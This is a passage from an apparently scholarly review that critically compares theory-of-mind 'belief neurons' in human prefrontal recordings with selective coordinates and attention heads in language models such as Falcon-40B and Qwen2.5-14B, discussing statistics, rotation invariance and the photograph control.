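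In Falcon-40b, the selective coordinates differed more between true and false beliefs on "correctly decoded" trials than on the others, by 0.60 standard deviations against 0.25. The researchers conclude that the coordinates appear to predict the model's performance. But "correctly decoded" means that the classifier was right about the trial, and a classifier will naturally do better on trials where the values it uses are further apart, whatever the model answers. The 2021 human study instead divided its trials by whether the patient answered correctly, and found that neurons were more informative when the patient did.

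### What the controls exclude

The first control removed the story and left only the sentence to complete. Average accuracy fell to 47%, and large models did no better than small ones. The models therefore did not score well just because one answer sounds more natural, as "on the counter" might for a wallet.

The second control put each story's words in random order, as in "Ned leaves tree. apple on is unaware". With these scrambled stories, 55% of answers were correct. The share of selective coordinates dropped significantly in the large models but not in the small ones, which had few to begin with. Decoding accuracy also fell to 55%. Since the scrambled stories contain all the original words, the presence of words like "unaware" or "fell" cannot by itself explain the results for the intact stories.

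However, scrambling a sentence also destroys its other meanings. A coordinate that responded to any report of an object falling, or to any remark that somebody had missed something, would lose its signal too. The 2021 study used photograph stories to narrow down the possible explanations, but the 2023 study left them out. Its coordinates may therefore respond to outdated records in general, and later work by Sahin and colleagues makes this a serious possibility.

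### The claim of a "striking resemblance"

Jamali, Williams and Cai conclude that the models' behaviour bears "a striking resemblance" to the activity of neurons involved in theory of mind, mainly because both systems contain units that respond differently to true and false beliefs. They also compare where the units lie. Selective coordinates are common in the models' middle and high layers and almost absent near the input. Similarly, brain scans show theory-of-mind activity in frontal, temporal and parietal areas but little in the occipital lobe, which handles early vision. The selective layers are also next to one another, which the researchers liken to the dense connections among theory-of-mind areas. They find the resemblance remarkable because people develop theory of mind over years of social life, whereas the models learned from text alone.

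The comparison of units is somewhat persuasive because the same kind of contrast, in closely related stories, produced a measurable difference in both systems. The arguments from location are much weaker. The design guarantees that selectivity is absent at a model's input. Neighbouring layers should resemble each other in any transformer because each layer only adds an update to the vector it receives. A coordinate that differs between the stories in layer 24 will therefore often still differ in layer 25. In addition, the human evidence on location comes from scans, because the 2021 electrodes sampled only one part of the frontal cortex.

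The researchers acknowledge two limits. First, they could not examine GPT-4, which was better at these tasks, because OpenAI does not release its hidden embeddings. Second, their method finds only coordinates that distinguish true from false beliefs, so it would miss any that respond to both alike, such as one that becomes active whenever a story is about what somebody thinks. They call their findings an "initial exploration" and note that selective units are much rarer in the models than in the brain.

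The paper does not appear to have been published in a journal, and the researchers had planned to release their code once a journal accepted it. Later studies of models' internals, such as that of Sahin and colleagues, test the idea with other stories and methods, so they do not repeat the measurement. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) write in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the 2023 result "could potentially be taken as suggestive evidence" of representations that mirror those in the brain. Their caution is appropriate because the models in the study mostly failed the task.

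### How models do on false beliefs now

GPT-4 was already far ahead of the open models. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested it in January 2024 on seven newly written stories. It had to judge whether statements about the characters' states of mind were true or false. The researchers count the reader's own thought as the first order, so a statement about what Tom thinks is order 2, and their hardest statements are order 6. GPT-4 was right on 89% of the statements overall and on all of those at order 2. The human scores were 90% and 96%, but each is based on the majority verdict of many people, which hides individual mistakes. The researchers report that GPT-4 beat adults at order 6, by 93% to 82%, but that difference was not statistically significant. The only significant gap was at order 5, where people did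 better.

Open models of roughly the sizes used in 2023 still score well below people on false-belief tests. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 of these models on 192 short passages. In each passage, a character puts an object somewhere and someone else moves it, either in front of that character or while the character is away. The researchers varied which location was mentioned first and which last, so a model could not succeed by always repeating the last one. Only 14 models responded reliably to what the character knew. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models, with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

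Trott and colleagues also found that both models and people chose the object's original location more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", perhaps because "thinks" suggests that the thought is wrong. The completions in the 2023 study use both kinds of verb ("Ned believes that", "Charles will look for"), so the verb may account for some of the variation in its scores.

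Frontier models released in 2025 get the standard task right almost every time. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each container. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container where the character believed the object was and 0% to the one that actually held it. In a comparable 2007 experiment, adults' own knowledge of the true location influenced their estimates. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not match GPT-5's result. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested GPT-5 on stories about things such as lies, jokes and sarcasm, and the model answered every question correctly and gave a correct justification each time.

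Success on the standard task is weak evidence by itself because such tests and their answers are all over the internet and probably in most training data, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out. Researchers have therefore looked for stories that models have not learned. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that builds stories one action at a time (someone enters, moves an object, or secretly watches) and tracks who knows what. A search procedure then favours stories that the model under test gets wrong. GPT-4o scored between 9% and 77% on different sets of these stories, and Llama-3.1-70B scored between 0% and 75%.

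The lowest scores show how badly these models could fail on well-chosen stories. They do not estimate how often a model fails in general, because the program selects stories that models get wrong. Not all the failures are about minds, either. Sclar and colleagues found that the models had trouble keeping track of where things were, which any answer about beliefs depends on. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar evidence. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman, a co-author of Hu and Sosa, made models fail with small changes to the classic stories, such as changing what an object is made of. If the cupboard in Tom's kitchen had glass doors, for example, he would see the jar as soon as he came back. Many of the models' errors disappeared when researchers spelled out such physical consequences, so the models seem to have had more trouble recognizing that Tom could see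 through the glass than working out what he would conclude from what he saw.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) adapted Sclar's program to a more demanding task, without selecting for cases that models fail. The model must give someone a particular belief by moving people and objects. To give Tom a false belief about where a jar is, for example, it would have to let him see the jar on the table, send him out, and then move the jar. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, whom the researchers had screened with two easy tasks. GPT-5's success varied more with the setting, such as a hotel or a military base, than the participants' success did. False beliefs were harder to produce than true ones for both people and models.

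The best models have thus long since surpassed the near-chance scores of 2023. But Hu and colleagues distinguish matching people's answers from matching the computation that produces them. They compare a model that passes a false-belief test with a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. Psychologists use the mirror test to find out whether an animal recognises its reflection, and the robot would pass it without recognising anything. Researchers would have to examine GPT-5's internal values to find out whether it works more like a person or more like the robot, but outsiders have no more access to those values than they had to GPT-4's in 2023.

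## Can the human and model results be compared number for number?

Jamali, Williams and Cai compare two percentages. In the 2021 recordings, 23% of neurons distinguished true from false beliefs, while in the language models at most 6.3% of coordinates in any layer did. They conclude that selective units are considerably rarer in the models. The percentages can't support that conclusion, because the two studies chose and tested their units differently and involved different kinds of variation. It is also doubtful that a coordinate is the right thing to compare with a neuron.

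### What each percentage is a share of

The human figure is 23%, or 49 of 212 neurons sampled wherever the wires happened to pass. If those 212 were a random sample of their patch of cortex, the share in the whole patch would probably lie between 18% and 29%. Jamali and colleagues report that the share varied between patients with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but each patient contributed only about 19 neurons, and samples that small would vary by about that much by chance alone. So 23% is a reasonable estimate for this patch, but it gives no information about the cortex a few centimetres away.

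The researchers measured every coordinate in the model, so the model figure involves no sampling of units. TII's description of the model with the highest share, *Falcon-40B-Instruct*, lists 60 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, or 491,520 coordinates in all. Jamali, Williams and Cai calculated the share for each layer separately and used the highest, from layer 25, to represent the model. This is like recording from 60 brain regions and reporting only the region with the highest share. Falcon had no selective coordinates up to layer 8, and no later layer exceeded 6.3%, so the share for the whole model is at most about 5.5%.

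### Counting false positives

The two studies also set different significance thresholds, 0.025 for the neurons and 0.05 for the coordinates. The 0.025 seems to be 0.05 divided by two. Jamali and colleagues mention a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, for their two comparisons of true with false, one for beliefs and one for photographs. They did not divide the threshold by the number of neurons.

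In layer 25 of Falcon, about 516 of the 8,192 coordinates (6.3%) passed the test. If 5% of coordinates passed by chance, about 410 would be false positives, leaving an excess of 106, or 1.3% of the layer. The same subtraction for the neurons removes about 5 of the 49 and leaves 44, or 21% of the sample. The choice of test doesn't explain this gap. When the 2021 researchers used a rank-sum test, which is equivalent to Mann–Whitney, 45 neurons (21%) still passed at 0.025, and applying that threshold to the model could only lower its 6.3%.

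The 8,192 tests are not independent, so the number of false positives could vary far more than a simple calculation suggests. If the tests were independent, that number would typically differ from 410 by only about 20, and 516, an excess of 106, would be more than five standard deviations too high. But the same 76 trials supply the data for every test, and many coordinates rise and fall together. In one pair of stories, for example, Mary puts fish in a jewellery box in the false-belief version and jewellery in the true-belief version. If a few more false-belief stories happened to mention food, every coordinate that responds to food might pass at once.

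### Why 5% is probably the wrong baseline

The Mann–Whitney test also ignores that the stories come in pairs that share a question and most of their words. This affects the 5% figure in the opposite direction from the previous problem.

The Mann–Whitney test can miss a small but consistent effect of false belief in a coordinate that mostly follows the topic of a story. Such a coordinate might be low for the wallet, higher for the apple and higher again for the jewellery box, and very slightly higher in the false-belief version within each pair. The false-belief value would then be higher in all 38 pairs, and a difference that consistent would occur by chance about once in 137 billion tries. The test would still miss it because nearly all of its 1,444 pairings compare trials from different stories, where the topic determines which value is higher. The false-belief value would be higher in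 741 pairings, or 51%, and a coordinate needs about 911 to pass.

Pairing suppresses false positives for the same reason. Let ρ be the correlation, in ranks, between the two members of a pair. The chance variation in the test's result then shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), and a threshold designed to let through 5% of coordinates with no real difference lets through only about

2 × [1 − Φ(1.96 / √(1 − ρ))],

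where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Correlation within pairs (ρ) | Coordinates that pass by luck | Expected number out of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 410 |
| 0.25 | 2.4% | 190 |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 46 |
| 0.8 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

Likewise, Pollak and Cohen found in *A comparison of the independent-samples t-test and the paired-samples t-test* that an unpaired t-test on positively correlated pairs does not exceed its stated false-positive rate.

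This may be why the early layers show almost nothing. The question starts out identical after both stories, and in the first few layers attention brings in only a little of the story, so the two members of a pair remain nearly identical and almost no coordinate can pass the test. A paired test might find many selective coordinates there. The increase in later layers is also ambiguous, because the correlation within pairs falls and the false-positive rate climbs back towards 5% as more of the story reaches the question, whether or not it concerns anyone's belief.

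The paper's own results suggest that well under 5% of coordinates pass by luck. If 5% did, even a model with no relevant information should show about that share in a typical layer, yet the best layers of the ten small models averaged 0.6%. Scrambling the words of the stories also brought the large models' share significantly below its usual average of 3.9%. So probably far fewer than 410 of Falcon's 516 coordinates are false positives, and most of the 516 may respond to something real in the stories.

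The researchers seem not to have corrected for the thousands of tests they ran, although a correction would also explain the empty early layers. Their methods section gives a threshold of 0.05 and refers to coordinates with "higher than chance responsiveness", but it does not mention any correction. The size of the differences suggests that there was none. A Bonferroni correction for 8,192 tests would select only coordinates whose averages for the two kinds of trial were about one standard deviation apart, while an uncorrected threshold requires a difference of about 0.45. The selective coordinates in layer 25 differed by an average of 0.60 standard deviations on the trials that the classifier got right and 0.25 on the rest, which fits an uncorrected threshold.

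A permutation test could replace these estimates with a direct measurement. For each pair, researchers would toss a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "true belief" and "false belief". They would then recount the selective coordinates in every layer and record the highest share. Repeating this thousands of times would show how often chance produces a share of at least 6.3%, accounting for the pairing, the correlated coordinates and the choice of the best layer. The 2023 paper reports no such test.

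### Noisy neurons and repeatable models

A neuron fires a different number of spikes each time a person hears the same sentence, whereas a model given the same text computes the same values, apart from tiny rounding differences. The variation in spike counts makes selectivity harder to detect in neurons. With 25 trials of each kind, the invented neuron that averages two spikes after false-belief stories and one after true-belief stories would pass the 2021 threshold about three times in four. A neuron with averages of 1.5 and 1.2 would pass only about one time in eleven. The recordings therefore probably missed many weakly selective neurons, and the real share of neurons that respond differently to true and false beliefs may be well above 23%. The noise also weakens any correlation between similar stories, so the false-positive rate for neurons should be close to its stated value.

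In a model, any difference in a coordinate's value between the two stories in a pair is caused by the text, however small it is, so the test only has to establish whether the difference is consistent across stories. Few coordinates in the later layers are likely to have an average difference of exactly zero, so nearly all of them would count as selective with enough stories. For example, a coordinate with a difference of 0.2 standard deviations has about a 14% chance of passing with 38 unrelated trials of each kind, and a 79% chance with 380. The percentage of selective coordinates therefore depends on the number of trials as well as on the model.

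The 2023 study also averaged each coordinate over all the tokens of the question. If a question has eight tokens and a coordinate distinguishes the two stories only at the last one, averaging shrinks the difference to an eighth of its size. Measuring only at the last token, as Sahin and colleagues did, could change the number of selective coordinates considerably.

### Two different links to performance

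The two papers' links to performance are not comparable either. The human link depends on whether the patient answered correctly, while the model study's contrast between trials depends only on whether the classifier was right. That contrast's P value, 1.6 × 10⁻⁶², is also misleadingly small. It matches a t-test that treats each of the 516 coordinates as an independent observation, although they all come from the same 76 trials.

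Jamali, Williams and Cai could have matched the human analysis more closely, because every model also completed a sentence about what each character believed. They could have checked whether the coordinates separated the stories better when the model then chose the right word. The models made enough errors for this check, getting an average of about 12 of the 38 true-belief questions and 18 of the 38 false-belief questions wrong.

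In the 2023 paper, models with a larger share of selective coordinates also tended to answer false-belief questions better. The 2021 study does not report the human equivalent, that patients with more selective neurons scored higher, and could hardly have detected it with 19 neurons per patient. The relation across models is also imprecise. On the fitted curve, models that are ten percentage points more accurate have 1.8 times as many selective coordinates, but the stated error allows anything from 1.2 to 2.9 times.

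### Is a coordinate the counterpart of a neuron?

The most basic difficulty is that a model's coordinates are largely arbitrary. For example, suppose a hidden vector has two numbers, which average (1, 0) for false beliefs and (0, 0) for true ones. Only the first coordinate distinguishes them, so half the coordinates are selective. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the first average to (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the second at (0, 0), so both coordinates now distinguish the two kinds of belief. The share of selective coordinates rises from 50% to 100%, although the vectors contain the same information.

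In a real transformer, such a rotation need not change anything the model does. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can multiply every hidden vector x by an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects it without changing its length, as long as one also adjusts the weights. If W is the matrix through which the next part of the model reads the vector, one replaces it with QᵀW, and

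(xQ)(QᵀW) = xW,

because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Everything computed from xW stays the same. The matrices that write to the hidden vector get the opposite adjustment, so the model gives the same output for every text. Engineers make practical use of this. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models in order to store their values in 4 bits each.

The proof applies to models that only rescale the vector by its length between blocks. Falcon uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of all the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that LayerNorm therefore treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the others. This makes little difference here, because Ashkboos and colleagues show how to move the subtraction into the neighbouring weights without changing the output. The rotation then works as before.

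One could rotate Falcon's axes so that the whole average difference between true and false beliefs in layer 25 lay along a single coordinate. The share of selective coordinates would fall from 6.3% to roughly one in 8,192, but Falcon would still give the same answer to every question about Charles and his wallet. No comparable operation exists for a brain, because each neuron is a physical cell with its own connections and firing threshold. A rotated set of firing rates would describe cells that don't exist.

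But in practice, coordinates are not completely arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) starts from the expectation that a model spreads each feature, a property of the text that it tracks, over many coordinates. Each of the d coordinates should then hold about 1/√d of the feature's size, or roughly a ninetieth in Falcon. But other researchers had found a few coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than the rest. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 such outliers among the 1,280 coordinates of a typical layer. When they rotated the model at random, its predictions were almost exactly as good as before, so it did not depend on its original axes.

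They tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its adjustments separately for each weight and so treats the existing axes as special. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation by reporting that a small model with 12 million parameters developed no special coordinates when trained with a simpler algorithm. Training can thus make some coordinates stand out, but this does not show that each coordinate has a meaning. The 2023 study of beliefs does not report whether its selective coordinates are among the outliers.

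Feed-forward units and attention heads would be better counterparts for neurons than the components of the hidden vector, because a count of selective units or heads would not depend on the choice of axes. Each feed-forward unit applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the hidden vector's components. That sum stays the same if the hidden vectors are rotated and the weights are adjusted to match. The same is true of what each attention head computes before the layer adds it to the hidden vector.

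### Mixed responses in both systems

Even a unit with a fixed identity may not correspond to a single concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes that individual units in neural networks often respond to several unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, applied this method to relations between words, such as "happy" and "sad". The information was spread over the middle layers of three models. Yet in the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, they could reliably change a classifier's judgement about the relation by editing at most 1% of the 32,768 dictionary entries. Researchers could count the entries selective for beliefs in the same way, but the percentage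 would depend on the size of the dictionary they chose to train.

The prefrontal neurons are also mixed, since 11 of the 49 belief neurons distinguished false from true photographs as well. A group of mixed neurons can still distinguish false from true beliefs without distinguishing false from true photographs. Suppose neuron A fires more for both false beliefs and false photographs, while neuron B fires more for false beliefs but less for false photographs. Their summed activity rises for false beliefs but stays level for false photographs, because the two photograph responses cancel. A classifier that weighted A and B equally could not distinguish false from true photographs. This may explain why a classifier trained on beliefs performed at chance on photographs despite the overlap between the two groups of neurons.

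### Comparing whole populations

These difficulties are a reason to compare populations of units instead of counting units. Jamali, Williams and Cai trained a classifier on all the coordinates of a layer, and its accuracy does not depend on which axes the model uses. Rotating the hidden vectors and the classifier's weights together changes neither the weighted sum nor the penalty on large weights (the sum of their squares).

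The similarity between the accuracies, 81% for Falcon and 78% for the 49 neurons, means little. The 81% is an average over all of Falcon's layers, including the uninformative early ones, so the best layers must have done better. The classifier for Falcon also had 8,192 repeatable values per trial, compared with 49 noisy ones for the patients, and accuracy in the patients rose as the researchers added neurons. Falcon's 81% is also based on only 76 trials, about 62 of them correct, and another 76 stories could easily have given anywhere from 72% to 90%.

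Even equal accuracy would not show that the two systems hold the same information. A classifier could reach 80% in one system by using what Tom saw and in the other by using something correlated with it. Patterns across units are more informative than accuracy alone. Sahin and colleagues summarise each experiment on their model as a list of 1,920 scores, one for each attention head, and compare whole lists. They also changed the outputs of 22 heads together, adding to each the average difference between its outputs in the two kinds of belief story. This moved the model's preference between the two answers by about 21 logits more than random changes of the same size did. When they shuffled the additions so that each head received one meant for another, the effect stayed within 1 logit of zero. The effect therefore depended on which head received which addition, and a count of selective heads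 would not have captured this.

The most direct comparison between brain and model would use the same stories in both. Researchers would measure how similar the activity is for every pair of stories, first in the neurons and then in the model, and check whether the two sets of similarities agree. This would not require matching individual neurons to coordinates in the model. But the existing recordings are poorly suited to this comparison, because the neurons come from different patients and sessions, and a neuron's response to a story is usually one or two spikes in a single second.

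## Do the units respond to beliefs or to any outdated record?

Whenever Tom has a false belief about the jar, the jar has moved and his belief is an outdated record of its position. An experiment that uses only belief stories therefore can't show whether a unit responds to false beliefs in particular or to any divergence between a record and reality. This divergence confound applies to every selective neuron and coordinate counted so far.

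Jamali and colleagues used stories about photographs to test whether neurons respond to any outdated record, and their belief classifier's accuracy fell to chance on these stories. The 2023 study of language models had no photograph control. Its story of Ned and the apple could have provided one if the study had added a question about the picture and a version in which the apple stays on the tree. In November 2026, Sahin and colleagues compared beliefs with photographs in two other models and found that much of the mechanism behind the models' answers about beliefs also works for photographs and computer code.

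### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Their stories follow three templates, about a food truck that changes streets, a woman who dyes her hair, and a library book that a librarian reshelves. In the false-belief version of the food truck story, Alice sees the truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice would go to find it. In the true-belief version, Alice watches Bob move the truck. The photograph versions replace Alice with a photographer, who takes a picture either before or after the move.

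The code prompts use a short Python program, with no people or pictures. The program creates a list a, makes b from it, and then changes one item in a. If the program sets b = a.copy(), b is a separate list and keeps the old item. If it sets b = a, b is an alias, a second name for the same list, so it has the new item. For example, if a[1] changes from R to S, b[1] is R after a copy and S after an alias. The copy corresponds to the false belief or the old photograph.

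The truck moves whether or not Alice sees it, and the list changes whether or not b is a copy, so a head that responded only to the change would behave the same way in both versions. Sahin and colleagues built three kinds of prompt pair to separate whether a record is outdated from the answer it leads to.

| Kind of pair | Source prompt | Target prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Only divergence differs | Alice misses the move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | Alice watches the move from Juniper to Elm (answer: Elm) |
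| Only the answer differs | Alice misses the move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | Alice misses the move from Juniper to Elm (answer: Juniper) |
| Both differ | Alice misses the move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | Alice watches the move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Juniper) |

They then patched and scored one attention head at a time, as in the earlier example with Tom's jar. In general terms, let p be the target prompt, p* the same prompt after the swap, t the target's correct answer, c the answer that the swap should favour, and f(p)[y] the logit for answer y. The causal mediation score of head h in layer ℓ is

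s(ℓ, h) = (f(p*)[c] − f(p*)[t]) − (f(p)[c] − f(p)[t]).

The score is how much the swap increases c's lead over t. When the answers differ, c is the source's answer. When only divergence differs, c is Juniper, which is correct in neither prompt, so a head can't score well just by carrying a street name.

For each combination of template and patching direction, the researchers averaged the scores over 129 to 198 pairs. In their main model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this gives each kind of pair in each domain a profile of 1,920 scores, one per head.

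### Separate heads for divergence and for the answer

The heads with large effects when only divergence differed lie mostly in layers 29–35 of the model's 48. Those with large effects when only the answer differed lie mostly in layers 36–46. The two profiles correlate at 0.21, and the two sets share five heads in the belief stories. So the model appears to register that Alice's belief is out of date and then retrieve the name of the street a few layers later.

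If these are separate steps, a head's effect when both things differ should be the sum of its effects when each differs alone. This was nearly the case. The summed profile correlated at 0.98 with the profile for pairs in which both differ, compared with 0.81 for the divergence profile alone and 0.72 for the answer profile. The match depends on individual heads and not just on layers. With negative scores set to zero, the correlation was 0.97, and shuffling the heads within each layer never gave more than 0.45. The addition is only approximate, because the sum fits best when the divergence effects are counted in full and the answer effects are scaled to about four fifths.

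A further experiment looked at how the first step influences the second. After layer 41, Sahin and colleagues took the average difference between the hidden vectors for false-belief and true-belief prompts, and added four times that difference to true-belief prompts. Before the change, 26 answer-retrieving heads in layers 42–46 gave 12.0% of their attention to the truck's current street and 6.8% to its old one. Afterwards the old street received more. (Retrieval of this kind resembles what other researchers call a lookback.)

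The effect on the model's answers was smaller. Accuracy on true-belief prompts fell from 93% to 64%, compared with 86% after a random change of the same size. On false-belief prompts, subtracting the difference left accuracy at 94%, about the same as after a random change, although the gap between the logits narrowed considerably. Restoring the original queries of the 26 heads reversed 21% of the shift in the logit gap on false-belief prompts and 58% on true-belief prompts. The divergence signal therefore affects where later heads attend, but it must also influence the answer by other routes.

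### How much do the three domains share?

The divergence profiles for beliefs and photographs correlate at 0.76, those for photographs and code at 0.85, and those for beliefs and code at 0.87. Oddly, the heads that matter for Alice's belief match those for copied lists better than those for photographs. These correlations can overstate the similarity, since most of the 1,920 scores are near zero and a few influential heads dominate the result. After correction for the number of heads, 49 had a significant effect in the belief stories and only 19 in the photograph stories, so at least 30 were significant for beliefs but not for photographs. This could reflect something specific to beliefs, but the threshold for photographs was also higher, and the second model had fewer significant heads for beliefs (38) than for photographs (47).

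A profile also shows only which heads matter. Two domains could use the same heads while those heads write quite different things into the hidden vector. The steering experiment tests this directly. Sahin and colleagues took the 32 heads with the strongest divergence effects in the belief stories, dropped those that were also among the 22 strongest for the answer, and were left with 22. For each head they computed d, the average difference between its outputs on up-to-date and outdated prompts, separately for beliefs, photographs and code. They then changed the head's output z on a new prompt to

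z + s |d_T| (d_S / |d_S|),

where d_S comes from the domain that supplies the direction, d_T comes from the domain under test, and s is +1 or −1, so that the change always pushes towards the opposite status. An outdated photograph, for instance, gets a push towards "up to date". The direction thus comes from one domain and the size of the push from the other. The outcome is the shift towards the wrong answer, beyond what a random direction of equal size produces.

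| Prompts under test | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 20.9 logits | 23.2 logits | 15.6 logits |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

(The percentages compare each effect with that of the domain's own direction.)

On belief prompts, the direction from photographs worked slightly better than the one from beliefs, and even the one from code had 75% of the belief direction's effect. The comparison favored the belief direction, because the researchers tested it on the same prompts they derived it from. The shifts are very large, since a change of 20.9 logits multiplies the odds of one answer against another by more than a billion. Most of what these 22 heads contribute to the answer about Alice is not specific to Alice having a mind.

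Transfer into the other two domains was weaker. The lowest figure, 23%, is for code directions on photograph prompts, even though the profiles for code and photographs correlate at 0.85. Evidently the same heads matter in both domains, but their outputs partly differ. Choosing the heads by their effect on belief stories may also have lowered these figures, since other heads may matter more in code. All the transfers were reliably larger than those of random directions, so the domains share a component, but "domain-general" fits the results on belief prompts better than it fits the table as a whole.

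The second model, Gemma-2-27B-it (1,472 heads), showed the same order of layers, overlapping divergence heads for beliefs and photographs, and effects that added up equally well (0.986). The researchers did not repeat the steering on this model, so the evidence that directions transfer comes from a single model.

### Outdated, cut off, or merely mentioned first?

In all the belief and photograph stories, the outdated answer is the place that comes first in the text. A head that selects the earlier place would therefore produce the same results as one that signals an outdated record, and in these stories the two descriptions correlate at more than 0.99. The code prompts can separate them. Sahin and colleagues varied which item the question asked about and put up to 32 filler items before or after the relevant lines, then compared the heads' outputs across 144 programs. The similarities between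 outputs closely followed the difference between copy and alias (0.85 for heads chosen on code and 0.78 for heads chosen on belief stories). No measure of position exceeded 0.30. In a final test, the answer was at the same position in both prompts, and the patched heads still had roughly 90% to 99% of their usual effect. Position is therefore an unlikely explanation in code, and by extension in the stories.

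Another set of programs raises doubt about whether the heads respond to an answer being outdated. When only one item of the list `a` changes, an earlier copy is still correct about all the others. Yet the heads' outputs correlated with whether the question was about the copy, and not significantly with whether the item in question differed between the two lists. It is as if the heads responded to Tom having missed the jar's move even when the question was about a spoon that nobody had touched. The correlation was modest (a partial correlation of 0.28 for the heads chosen on code and 0.21 for those chosen on stories), and the item's position correlated more strongly with the outputs.

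If the result holds, the signal may mark a record that no longer receives updates, whether or not the record is wrong. The stories can't test this, because every character with a true belief has seen or heard about the change. They don't include the usual true-belief story for the patients, in which a character leaves and nothing changes, so the character's belief stays accurate without being updated. Patching the same heads in stories of that kind would show whether they respond to a belief being false or to its no longer being updated.

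The heads are unlikely to be signalling error, because they respond in much the same way across the three domains, and only Alice is mistaken. An old photograph is still a true record of its moment, and a copied list contains no mistake.

### Why did the human neurons behave differently?

The classifier trained on patients' responses to beliefs failed on photographs. In the nearest equivalent test on the model, the belief direction had 68% of the effect of the photographs' own direction on photograph prompts. This is the sharpest difference between the two systems. The patients' stories should, if anything, have made transfer easier, because in most of them the jar moved in the false version and stayed put in the true one, for both beliefs and photographs. A classifier that relied on neurons tracking only this movement would have worked on photographs too. The model's prompts did not allow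 that shortcut because the object always moves.

How much we can conclude from the difference depends on the methods. Sahin and colleagues changed the outputs of attention heads and observed the effect on the model's answer, whereas Jamali and colleagues only recorded firing rates. A failure to decode is weaker evidence than a failure to steer would be, because noise alone can cause it. We would also need to know how accurate a classifier trained on photographs would be with the same 49 neurons. If its accuracy were 75%, the belief classifier's failure would mean that the two signals are different, but if it were 53%, there would have been almost no information about photographs for any classifier to find.

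The two studies differ even more in coverage. The researchers could test every head in the model and then concentrate on the ones that mattered, while the wires sampled only a few hundred neurons from one strip of cortex. A general detector of outdated records could lie elsewhere in the brain and send its output to these neurons only when the question is about a person.

The model experiments also have gaps. The patching changed heads only at the last token, after the model had processed the whole prompt. By then it must have determined whether Alice saw the truck leave, or whether the photographer came before or after the move. These are different problems, and the heads that solve the one about Alice could be specific to seeing and believing but not show up in the scores. The method would also miss a head that responds equally to true and false beliefs, because swapping its output between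 the two would change nothing. Sahin and colleagues accept that belief-specific circuits may exist, and that with three simple templates the model could be using strategies that would fail on more varied stories. They did not test beliefs about beliefs.

The two results are therefore compatible. The model uses one stage of answering false-belief questions for questions about photographs and code too. The frontal neurons sampled in the patients did not behave like general detectors of a mismatch between a record and reality. The model could still have units that are more selective than such detectors, and the human brain could still have a stage that handles both beliefs and other records.

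The human neurons may also respond to anything that is wrong about the present, a category broader than beliefs but narrower than outdated records. It includes Tom's belief and the unplugged sign in Iao and Leekam's experiment, which pointed to the wrong box, but not a photograph, which only shows the past. A neuron that responded to this whole category would pass the photograph test and look like a belief neuron. The patients heard no stories about signs, so their recordings can't rule this out.

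### The dispute over the temporoparietal junction

Neuroscientists have argued about the same confound in brain scans for over twenty years, mostly in studies of the TPJ. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) introduced the photograph control to imaging in *People thinking about thinking people*. Earlier studies had compared false-belief stories with stories about physical causes, such as a pot of water boiling dry, and only the belief stories involved a false representation. Saxe and Kanwisher therefore added stories about outdated photographs. In one belief story, John tells Emily that he has a Porsche when his car is really a Ford. In one photograph story, the wind blows an apple off its branch while the film is being developed.

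The TPJ responded more to the belief stories than to the photograph stories. In seven participants whose TPJ the researchers had located in a separate experiment, activity rose 1.6% above its resting level for beliefs and 0.7% for photographs. Another comparison involved no false representations. Stories about what people want, such as parents who hope to hold a birthday party outside, produced more TPJ activity than descriptions of what people look like. Those descriptions produced no more activity than descriptions of objects such as planets.

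Comparing false beliefs with photographs became standard, and the meta-analysis *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* draws on 15 studies that did so. The main objection is that the photograph stories are harder. Saxe and Kanwisher knew that their participants took longer to answer about photographs (2.8 seconds) than about beliefs (2.6 seconds), but reasoned that difficulty could not explain extra activity for the easier stories. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011) argued in *False belief vs. false photographs* that it could. Activity in the right TPJ falls when people hold more in working memory, so a harder control task could reduce it and make beliefs look special by comparison.

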